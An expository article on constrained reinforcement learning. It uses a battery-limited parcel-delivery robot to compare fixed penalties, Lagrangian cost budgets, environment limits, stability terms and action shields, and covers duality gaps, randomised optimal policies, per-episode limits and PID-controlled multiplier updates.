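# Cost, budget and stability terms in reinforcement learning: do they produce constrained behaviour?

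## Rewards, costs, penalties and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring a higher total. Researchers have used it to build game-playing programs, control robots and refine language models. Designers often also want the program to save energy, stay under a budget, or hold a quantity such as temperature or battery level steady. They can build these goals into training in several ways, which differ considerably in what they reward and even more in what they can guarantee.

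### A robot that delivers parcels

An invented task will introduce the vocabulary. A robot carries parcels around an office building on a battery that holds 100 units of charge, and it can recharge at a dock in the lobby. A shift lasts 200 time steps. At each step the robot can drive fast, drive slowly, wait or, if it is at the dock, recharge. The task resembles a teaching example in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, in which a robot collects empty cans and has to choose between searching, waiting and going home to recharge. If its battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue it.

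The robot's control program is the agent. Everything the agent acts on is the environment, which here includes the corridors, the people in them and the battery. The state $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$: where the robot is, which parcels are waiting, how much charge remains. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, say 1 for each parcel delivered and 0 otherwise. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the current state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode, in this case one shift. The return is the total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted:

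$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a parcel delivered 50 steps from now counts for about 0.6 of one delivered immediately. The choice of $\gamma$ matters for anything that runs on a battery. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns the most reward immediately, but leaving to recharge may earn more over the whole mission. With $\gamma$ near zero, the drone would learn to hover until it lost power.

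The same policy does not earn the same return every day, since lifts are slow and people get in the way. Training therefore aims at the expected return, the average over all the episodes that a policy might produce:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

This objective doesn't reward saving charge for its own sake. The robot may well get the highest return by driving fast everywhere, refilling at the dock and driving fast again. Suppose the building's manager wants it to use less electricity. The manager first needs to record a second number at each step, the cost $c_t$, which here is the units of charge used. Its expected total, $J_C(\pi)$, has the same form as $J_R(\pi)$ with $c_t$ in place of $r_t$. The manager then has to decide how to use this total.

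### Five ways to limit the battery

The simplest option is a fixed penalty, which subtracts the cost from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - \beta c_t)\Big]$$

Here $\max_\pi$ means "find the policy that makes the following as large as possible", and $\beta$ is a coefficient, chosen by the designer before training, that sets how many parcels a unit of charge is worth. Without discounting, a delivery to a far floor that uses 60 units nets $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ at $\beta = 0.01$, so it is worth making. At $\beta = 0.02$ the same delivery nets $-0.2$, so the robot does better to leave the parcel, and if every parcel is that far away, the best policy is to stay in the lobby all day.

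Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections to this method in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, a designer with a specific requirement cannot work out the matching coefficient before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a coefficient that leads to a good final policy does nothing to keep costs within bounds while the agent is still learning.

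The alternative they favour is to state the limit directly:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The new symbol $d$ is the cost limit, or budget, for instance 80 units of charge per shift. The manager no longer has to say how many parcels a unit of charge is worth. Reducing use from 95 units to 80 is compulsory, but reducing it further to 60 earns no extra reward, whereas a fixed penalty rewards every unit saved.

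This is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, separate from the reward, each with its own limit. The parcel robot could have one for charge and another for bumping into people. Ray and colleagues call this framework the de facto standard and credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. But Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of Markov decision processes with added constraints to a chapter that Derman published in 1970.

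Most training algorithms can only push a single number upwards, so practitioners usually fold the limit back into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \Big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

The inner bracket is the overshoot, the amount by which expected cost exceeds the limit. $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty coefficient that training raises when cost exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. The "min" rules out any policy that overshoots, because increasing $\lambda$ would lower the expression without bound. If a policy stays under the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, where the penalty vanishes. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price for violating the constraint.

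The Lagrangian method is mathematically very close to the fixed penalty. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat a multiplier held constant throughout training as one version of the method. In that version, no policy can affect the term $\lambda d$, so the objective reduces to the fixed penalty with $\beta = \lambda$. The Lagrangian method and the fixed penalty can still lead to different policies, because for some limits no single coefficient picks out a policy whose cost falls at the limit.

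A third approach puts the limit into the environment. Say the charger is out of service, and the shift ends early if the battery runs flat:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad b_0 = B, \quad b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t$$

The charge left at step $t$ is $b_t$, and the starting charge is $B$ (100 units). The episode stops at step $\tau$, which is step 200 or the first step at which $b_t$ reaches zero, whichever comes first. The reward contains no cost term. Running out of charge lowers the reward only through the parcels that the robot then fails to deliver, so the robot has a strong incentive to save charge in the morning and almost no incentive at step 195. The robot cannot use more than 100 units however carelessly it drives, so its total consumption shows very little about what it has learned. Its pacing is more informative, for example whether it passes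 up a distant parcel early in the shift to save enough charge for three near ones later.

The same device works for an ordinary cost limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines a running count of unspent budget, which starts at the limit and falls by each step's cost (with a correction if costs are discounted). If costs are never negative, an episode's total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. This turns a limit on a whole shift into a limit on each step, and an agent that can see the count has the information it needs to slow down in time.

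The fourth approach rewards stability. The charger works again, and the designer picks a setpoint, a target level for the battery:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(r_t - \kappa\,(b_t - b^*)^2\big)\Big]$$

The setpoint is $b^*$, say 60 units, and $\kappa$ sets how much deviations matter. Squaring the difference makes large deviations count disproportionately and treats both directions alike, so a battery at 80 brings the same deduction as one at 40. Some designers drop $r_t$ and make stability the entire task, so the parcel robot's best policy is to get to 60 units and stay there. Even with $r_t$ included, the term depends only on the battery's level and does not limit consumption. A robot that drives hard and recharges constantly can hold a steady level while drawing a lot of electricity.

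Finally, the designer can leave the objective unchanged and block certain actions. For example, a rule might forbid the robot to leave the dock unless it has enough charge to get to its destination and back. Bista calls a module that enforces such a rule a shield. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the shield removes the forbidden ones (an action mask). If it chooses a continuous quantity such as motor speed, the shield can substitute a nearby permitted value. Training should then attribute the outcome to the action the robot carried out, not the one it proposed.

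Blocking is probably the strongest of the five for a limit that a designer can check step by step, but its reliability depends on the rule. If the rule underestimates the charge a trip takes, the robot can obey it and still get stranded. Bista also notes that a policy trained behind a shield may come to rely on it, while a policy that gets its shield only after training may never have learned to avoid the forbidden actions.

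### What "constrained behaviour" can mean

The claim that one of these methods produced constrained behaviour may mean several things, some much weaker than others. Each experiment discussed below is evidence only for the meaning that the experimenters measured, and any stronger claim remains open until someone tests it.

In the weakest sense, behaviour is constrained if its cost is lower than it would be without the cost term. A designer can test this by training two identical robots, one with the term and one without. If the robot without it consumes 150 units a shift and the robot with it consumes 110, the term has had an effect, but the second robot is still well over a limit of 80. With a fixed penalty, this is often the only comparison available, because the designer never stated a limit.

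Average compliance means that mean cost over many episodes is at or below the limit. This is what the standard constrained problem requires, and it allows individual episodes to exceed the limit. For example, nine shifts at 70 units and one at 170 average 80, which meets a limit of 80. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the usual condition bounds expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that every run stays under $d$. Experimenters also cannot observe the expected cost. They estimate it from a finite number of test runs, which may not include a rare, very high-cost shift.

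Discounting loosens the condition further. If the training objective discounts costs at $\gamma = 0.99$, a unit of charge used at the end of a 200-step shift counts as about 0.14 of a unit, so a robot can keep its discounted consumption within the limit while its actual consumption far exceeds it.

Per-episode compliance is stricter, and requires the cost to be at or below the limit in every single episode:

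$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t \le d\Big] = 1$$

where $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ is the probability over the episodes that policy $\pi$ produces. According to Wachi and colleagues, requirements of this kind usually bring a higher level of safety and a lower reward. There is middle ground, which Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, had already marked out in 2006: the designer can set a maximum probability with which individual episodes may break the limit, for example one shift in a hundred.

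A limit on an average can sometimes also limit a probability. Suppose the cost is 1 for each step the robot spends stranded with a flat battery and 0 otherwise. The chance of getting stranded at all cannot exceed the expected number of stranded steps, so keeping that expected number at or below 0.01 keeps the chance at or below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost built on this principle, and shows that the guarantee holds exactly without discounting and is slightly weaker with it. Meeting the limit on the probability does not guarantee meeting the limit on the average. A robot that gets stranded in 1% of shifts and stays stranded for 50 steps each time meets the first limit, but its expected number of stranded steps is 0.5, fifty times the second.

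Any of these kinds of compliance can hold after training, during training, or both. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when compliance is guaranteed, and many of those they list under the expected-cost limit have no guarantee during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a real robot might block the lift a few hundred times before it learned to monitor its battery. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the finished policy.

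In its most demanding sense, constrained behaviour means compliance that persists when conditions change or the penalty is removed. Expected cost is an average over a particular set of situations, so a policy that averages 80 units in one building may average 130 in a building with ramps, or with an old battery that drains faster. None of the four objectives above rules this out.

The effect of removing a limit depends on how it was imposed. A finished policy no longer receives rewards, so deleting $\beta$ or $\lambda$ after training does not change what the robot does. If training continues without the penalty, every update favours deliveries alone, and the habits the penalty produced last only as long as they help with deliveries. A shield blocks actions at every step while the robot is working, so switching it off lets the robot take those actions from the next step on.

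## When a penalty is equivalent to a limit, and when it is not

Training against a fixed penalty with the right coefficient sometimes produces the same policy as imposing a limit on average cost. But it can fail to do so even when the designer knows the right coefficient exactly. An example with a single delivery and two possible routes shows why.

### Two routes to one delivery

Suppose each episode is one delivery by the parcel robot. The short route earns a reward of 10 and uses 4 units of charge. The long route is slower and earns only 6, but it runs over a charging strip and uses no net charge. The manager allows an expected cost of 2 units of charge per delivery.

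With a fixed penalty, the short route scores $10 - 4\beta$ and the long route scores 6, so the short route scores higher when $\beta$ is below 1 and the long route when $\beta$ is above 1. A robot that takes the higher-scoring route spends either 4 units per delivery, which is twice the limit, or nothing, and no value of $\beta$ makes it spend 2.

The robot can also randomise. If it takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $4p$. The limit permits any $p$ up to one half, and return rises with $p$, so the best policy is to take the short route with probability one half on each delivery. Its expected return is 8 and its expected cost is 2.

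At $\beta = 1$ exactly, every value of $p$ scores $(6 + 4p) - 4p = 6$. The coin flip therefore scores the same as always taking the short route, which incurs twice the cost limit. The coin flip is one of the best policies under this penalty, but the penalised objective does not favour it over the others.

The manager may also be surprised that, with the coin flip, half the deliveries cost 4 units. More training would not change this, because the coin flip is the exact solution to the problem as the manager stated it. To keep every delivery within 2 units, the manager would have to settle for the long route and a return of 6.

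### Why a limit on the average leads to mixing

The two-route task contains a single decision. In a longer task, an early action changes which states come later, so return is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities. It becomes linear after a change of variables, which Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, sets out for tasks with finitely many states and actions. The new variable is the visit frequency of each pair of state and action, also called the occupancy measure:

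$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected return is then a weighted sum of the shares, with the rewards as weights, and expected cost is another weighted sum. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d$$

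together with one bookkeeping equation for each state:

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a')$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving there from $s'$ after action $a'$. The equation ensures that the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there from a previous state. The objective and constraints are now linear, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The solution also gives the policy, since the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is the share of time in $s$ that the solution assigns to $a$.

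Without the cost limit, this linear programme always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. A cost limit cuts off part of the region and creates new corners part-way along the old edges. The coin-flip policy is at one of these new corners. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a problem with $n$ limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. A robot with thousands of possible situations and one limit on charge therefore needs to randomise in at most one situation.

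Limits on averages also cause problems for the usual way of finding an optimal policy. The Bellman equations work out the best action in each state from the best that can follow it, regardless of what happened before. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that these equations may not hold under an expected-cost limit, although linear programming still works. The reason is that the best action in a state can depend on what happens in other episodes, as an example of Szepesvári's shows. An agent starts in either a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. Starting on the right earns 1 on the main reward and 1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. On the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second score. If it always starts on the left,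 it must stay. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, the points it earns on the second score when it starts on the right allow it to move from the left with probability two thirds.

Some designers will not want a policy that chooses actions at random. Szepesvári mentions that choosing at random what a customer sees creates problems of accountability and explanation. But the best deterministic policy can earn far less reward than the best randomized one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

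### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For each fixed value of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, let

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big]$$

In the two-route task, always taking the short route gives $10 - 2\lambda$ and always taking the long route gives $6 + 2\lambda$, so $g(\lambda)$ is the larger of the two. It equals 9 at $\lambda = 0.5$, 8 at $\lambda = 1$ and 9 again at $\lambda = 1.5$. $g$ is never below the best return that complies with the limit, because the penalty term doesn't reduce the value of a compliant policy. The lowest value of $g$ is the dual value, and the difference between it and the best compliant return is the duality gap. In this task the dual value and the best compliant return are both 8, so the gap is zero.

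Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds in general for problems with limits on expected totals. They assume bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the limits with room to spare, as the long route does. The proof takes the best policies for two different cost limits and averages their visit frequencies. Some policy produces the averaged frequencies, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The curve of best return against permitted cost therefore never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points. In the two-route task, the best return is $6 + d$ for limits $d$ up to 4, and 10 for higher limits. The curve's slope at the manager's limit is 1, which is also the best multiplier, because permitting one more unit of charge raises the best return by one unit.

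The theorem guarantees that the best multiplier gives the correct maximum return, 8, but not that a policy trained at that multiplier will comply with the limit. Two years later, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed that every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised objective at the best multiplier, but that this objective may have other maximisers, which break the limit or earn too little. If there is only one maximiser, it therefore solves the constrained problem. There must be several when the constrained optimum has to randomise, because the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has at least one deterministic optimum.

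One example is a monitoring task with a central location and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible in the centre. From the centre it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. Choosing among the permitted moves at random solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose weighted rewards for time in each region replace the two requirements. If both weights are below 1, the agent goes to the centre as often as it can, which is half the time. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the weights don't indicate which policy to choose.

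Other researchers have drawn conclusions from the theorem that are too strong for the two-route task. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) cites it as a guarantee that the Lagrangian approach converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data. Spoor and colleagues describe training at the optimal multiplier as equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Apart from random exploration, Girstl and colleagues' agents pick the highest-scoring action, so at any fixed multiplier such an agent would keep taking the same route.

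A multiplier that keeps changing behaves differently. Suppose it starts at 0 and, after each round of training, changes by 0.15 times the overshoot. The robot takes the short route and overshoots by 2, so the multiplier climbs to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.2. At 1.2 the robot switches to the long route and undershoots by 2, so the multiplier drops back to 0.9 and the robot returns to the short route. It then keeps alternating, and its average return of 8 and average cost of 2 are exactly right. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will always take the same route, and whether it complies depends on the round in which training stopped.

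Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that this kind of alternation works in general. Under fairly standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and the return is close to optimal if the multiplier changes in small steps. Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy receives the current multiplier as an extra input, learns the best behaviour for each value, and switches between behaviours as the multiplier changes. The multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its requirements. In a simulated test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square, and it met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it suits a continuous patrol better than a robot whose budget covers one shift.

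Szepesvári suggests instead updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. Most published methods do the opposite, which in his small simulation left the policy swinging between extremes. When he reversed the speeds, the policy settled on the correct mixture, though slowly and with oscillations. He says he had not seen a complete analysis of the reversed scheme.

These difficulties matter less when the best policy hardly randomises. Paternain and colleagues tested their method on a gridworld, a small map of squares, where an agent could reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with at least 99% probability. The agent learned to use the safe bridge. The best policy would probably have crossed the unsafe bridge 1% of the time, but an agent that never crosses it loses very little.

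Paternain and colleagues show that when the policy is a neural network, the gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy, including a randomised one. They concede that many networks in use cannot, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the action is a steering angle, such a network might have trouble with the two routes, because the average of left and right could lead straight into the wall between them.

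### When mixing is not an option

An example from outside reinforcement learning seems at first to contradict the theorem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use it to argue that deep learning relies too much on fixed penalties. The task is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ so as to

$$\text{minimise } \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon$$

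As $x$ rises, the cosine falls and the sine grows, so the best choice is the largest $x$ the limit allows, $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ that gives a cosine of 0.8. The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$, whose graph is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where the sine is 0 but the cosine is at its largest. At $c = 1$ the two ends tie. No coefficient gives the constrained solution, not even the Lagrange multiplier at that solution, which is 0.75 when $\epsilon = 0.6$.

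This problem has a duality gap. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the best bound that any multiplier can give is 0.4, while the true optimum is 0.8. The gap disappears if $x$ can be chosen at random and the limit applies to the average. Picking $x = 0$ with probability 0.4 and $x = \pi/2$ with probability 0.6 gives an average sine of exactly 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4, which equals the bound. The theorem and the counterexample are consistent because Paternain and colleagues allow randomised policies and limit an average, whereas Ramirez and colleagues require a single value of $x$ that meets the limit itself.

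The parcel robot can face the same difficulty. Suppose there is also a middle route that earns 7 at a cost of 2, and the robot must always take the same route. The middle route is then the best one within the limit. Under a fixed penalty, however, it beats the short route only if the coefficient is above 1.5, and the long route only if the coefficient is below 0.5, so no coefficient makes it the best choice. A robot that may randomise would not choose the middle route either, because a coin flip between the short and long routes earns an average of 8 at the same average cost. The middle route is the right answer only if the limit applies to each delivery, and then no fixed coefficient makes the robot choose it.

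### The argument for limits over penalties

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that anyone with a non-negotiable requirement should start from the constrained problem, because a penalty is not always equivalent to a constraint and its coefficient is hard to tune. They argue that a poor coefficient changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor learning rate only makes the solution worse. In one example, at least half of a network's connections had to be zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took five rounds of training, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. In another, a classifier had to assign at least 70% of cases to one class. Only a narrow range of coefficients gave a satisfactory result, while the Lagrangian method worked with a wide range of step sizes. Updating the multipliers added about 5% to training time in the classification task and under 2% in the sparse-network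 task.

Their remaining objection is that a penalty lets the learner trade away a requirement. The training objective doesn't include the limit, so the designer finds out only after training whether the system meets it, and may then be tempted to relax it for a small gain in performance.

Ramirez and colleagues concede several points to defenders of penalties. Penalties fit into standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. When the aim is a preference with no particular threshold, such as using less electricity, a penalty describes it better than a limit would. Constrained training can be unstable and harder to set up, and a system that meets a requirement on its training data may fail it on new data. They reply that most of these are reasons to improve constrained methods, and that penalties do not make compliance carry over to new data either.

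Their argument about tuning seems sound, although the experiments are small and none involves reinforcement learning. How sharply a robot's behaviour responds to the coefficient would have to be measured in simulation. Their argument about softening needs a qualification for the parcel robot, because a constraint keeps a requirement hard only if it is the constraint the designer meant. The standard limit on expected cost is already soft for a single episode, since the optimal coin flip lets the robot overspend on one delivery and offset it with a saving on the next.

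### Limits that every episode must meet

A limit on expected cost still constrains individual episodes a little, by the same reasoning that bounded the robot's chance of getting stranded. If costs are never negative and average at most 2, then at most half of the episodes can cost 4 or more. The coin flip reaches this bound exactly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that the multiplier cannot correct an uneven spread of costs, because its adjustment depends only on the difference between the mean cost and the limit. They propose checking the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which is 4 for the coin flip and 170 for the earlier example of ten shifts that averaged 80 units. This test is stricter but still allows some episodes to exceed the limit.

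Damage can vary widely between episodes even in a very small task. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a task in which the optimal policy under an expected-damage limit of $c$ moves left with probability $c/(1+c)$. If each move left does one unit of damage and the episode ends when the agent first chooses another action, a limit of 5 gives a 5/6 probability of moving left. About one episode in three then ends with more than 5 units of damage.

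McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit, under which accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every moment of every episode. Their motivating example is a car, which stops when it runs out of fuel even if its average fuel use is within the limit. They prove that a policy that is optimal under a limit on expected cost can exceed the strict limit by any amount. Lowering the expected limit does not solve this, because the resulting policy can be arbitrarily poor. In the example of the three routes, suppose that no delivery may cost more than 2, and the manager tries to ensure this by lowering the permitted average from 2 to 1. The robot then takes the short route a quarter of the time instead of half. It still takes the short route sometimes until the permitted average reaches zero, at which point it always takes the long route and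 earns 6. It never takes the middle route, which would have earned 7.

Under a strict limit, unlike a limit on expected cost, a policy does not need to randomise. McMahan and Zhu show that any randomised policy can be replaced by a deterministic one that also stays within the budget and earns at least as much reward. However, the policy now needs to remember what it has spent. For example, a robot's first trip might cost 0 or 2 units, depending on whether the lift is working, and an optional second trip might cost 2. With a budget of 2, the robot should make the second trip only if the first cost nothing. A robot that does not know what it has spent must either always skip the second trip or sometimes overspend. The running count of unspent budget described earlier provides this memory.

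The linear programme no longer helps under a strict limit, because a small change in the budget can have a large effect. If the manager reduces the strict limit from 2 to 1.99, the middle route becomes unavailable and the best return drops from 7 to 6. Under an expected limit, the same reduction lowers the best return from 8 to 7.99. McMahan and Zhu also prove that finding the best policy under a strict limit is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. Such a task can encode the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. With two or more strict limits, even finding a policy that complies can be NP-hard.

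These are worst cases. The problem is hard because the agent may have to distinguish many different running totals, so it gets easier when costs come in whole units. A battery measured in whole units from 0 to 100, for example, has at most 101 levels. For other costs, McMahan and Zhu give efficient approximate methods that exceed the budget by at most a small chosen margin, provided that individual costs are not too large.

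### Can a limit be rewritten as a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. If so, any constrained problem should be expressible as an ordinary reward problem. Szepesvári argues that this is often impossible. The only best policy under a constraint may be a coin flip, whereas an ordinary reward on the same states and actions always has a deterministic optimum. He therefore calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one can merge rewards and costs at the optimal multiplier and then solve the merged problem. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, though methods designed for a single reward remain useful inside an algorithm that keeps readjusting the multiplier.

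Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, accept the mathematics but dispute what counts as a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over them, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when those preferences obey five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. Constrained problems can violate two of the first four.

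The two routes show both failures. Under an expected limit of 2, the manager prefers the long route because the short route is not permitted. If there is a 50% chance that the robot will take the long route whatever the manager picks, picking "long" still leads to the long route for certain, but picking "short" leads to a coin flip between the two routes. The coin flip complies with the limit and earns 8, so the manager now prefers "short". This reversal violates the axiom of independence, because the added chance was the same for both choices. The axiom of continuity requires that some blend of the best and worst options be exactly as good as the one in between. The manager ranks the coin flip first, the long route second and the short route last. But adding any further chance of the short route to the coin flip breaks the limit, so no blend of the two is exactly as good as the long route.

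Bowling and colleagues therefore place such problems outside the hypothesis, whereas Szepesvári counts them against it. The reversal looks odd as a preference about a single delivery. It makes more sense for a manager who pays one electricity bill for a thousand deliveries and cares about the average.

A penalty comes closer to reproducing a limit that applies to every episode. In the three-route task, deducting more than 3 from the reward for any delivery whose cost exceeds 2 units makes the middle route the best choice, so the robot does not need to randomise. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties, which apply only to violations, from their criticism. But the deduction has to grow as violations become rarer. If a gamble raises expected return by 1 and breaks the limit once in a thousand episodes, only a deduction of more than 1,000 will deter the robot. Whatever deduction the designer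 chooses, a small enough risk of breaking the limit will still be worth taking.

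## Simulated robots trained under cost limits

Simple arithmetic gives the right multiplier for the delivery robot with two routes, but not for a simulated robot with a dozen joints and a neural-network policy. Nobody knows in advance how much return such a robot can earn at each level of cost, so training has to improve the policy and search for the multiplier at the same time. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated robots that earn reward for reaching targets or running fast, and incur costs for touching hazards, speeding or drawing power.

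### How training adjusts the multiplier

Training runs in rounds. In round $k$ the agent completes some episodes with its current policy, the program averages their cost, and the standard rule changes the multiplier in proportion to the overshoot:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_{C,k} - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat J_{C,k}$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ is a step size. This is a gradient update, since the overshoot is the slope of the penalty term with respect to $\lambda$. The maximum keeps $\lambda$ from going negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward the agent for incurring costs.

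The program also updates the policy, but only by a small step towards a higher value of $J_R - \lambda J_C$. The two-route robot switched routes as soon as $\lambda$ passed 1, whereas a neural network takes many rounds to change its behaviour. Suppose the pursuit of reward raises a robot's cost by 10 units per round and the penalty lowers it by $10\lambda$, so that cost holds steady when $\lambda$ is 1. With a limit of 25, a step size of 0.1 and an initial cost of 20, the cost and the multiplier go round in a cycle:

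| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | 20 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Multiplier after the update | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In round 4 the cost is falling but still above the limit of 25, so the multiplier rises again. In round 5 the cost is below the limit, but it keeps falling because the multiplier is still well above 1. Over a full cycle the cost averages exactly 25, but it exceeds the limit in half the rounds.

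*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies the standard rule for updating the multiplier as integral control, in which the correction is a running total of past errors. This total keeps growing until the error changes sign, so it peaks too late. In the paper's simulations of a four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

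Platt and Barr had analysed the underlying mathematics in 1988, for a smoothly changing system whose cost must equal its limit. Let $x$ stand for the policy's parameters, $f(x)$ for the quantity to minimise (here, minus the return), $g(x)$ for the overshoot and $\alpha$ for the multiplier's step size. The two updates then combine into the equation of a spring with friction:

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

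The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit, and the matrix $A$ supplies the friction. If friction acts in every direction, the system eventually settles at the limit, though it may oscillate on the way. But the friction comes only from the curvature of $f$ and $g$, which isn't guaranteed to provide enough.

Stooke and colleagues replaced the standard rule with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a common method in industrial engineering:

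$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

$\Delta_k$ is the current overshoot, $I_k$ is the running total of overshoots (never less than zero), and $\partial_k$ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the formula reduces to the standard rule.

The proportional term responds immediately to the current overshoot and disappears as soon as the overshoot does. In the spring equation, it adds $\beta\,\nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the term, which can only increase the friction. In the example above, setting both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.1 changes the sequence of costs to 20, 30, 30, 25, after which it stays at 25. The integral term is still necessary because, with the proportional term alone, $\lambda$ reaches 1 only when the overshoot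 is 10, so the cost would settle at 35. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing towards the limit, before any violation.

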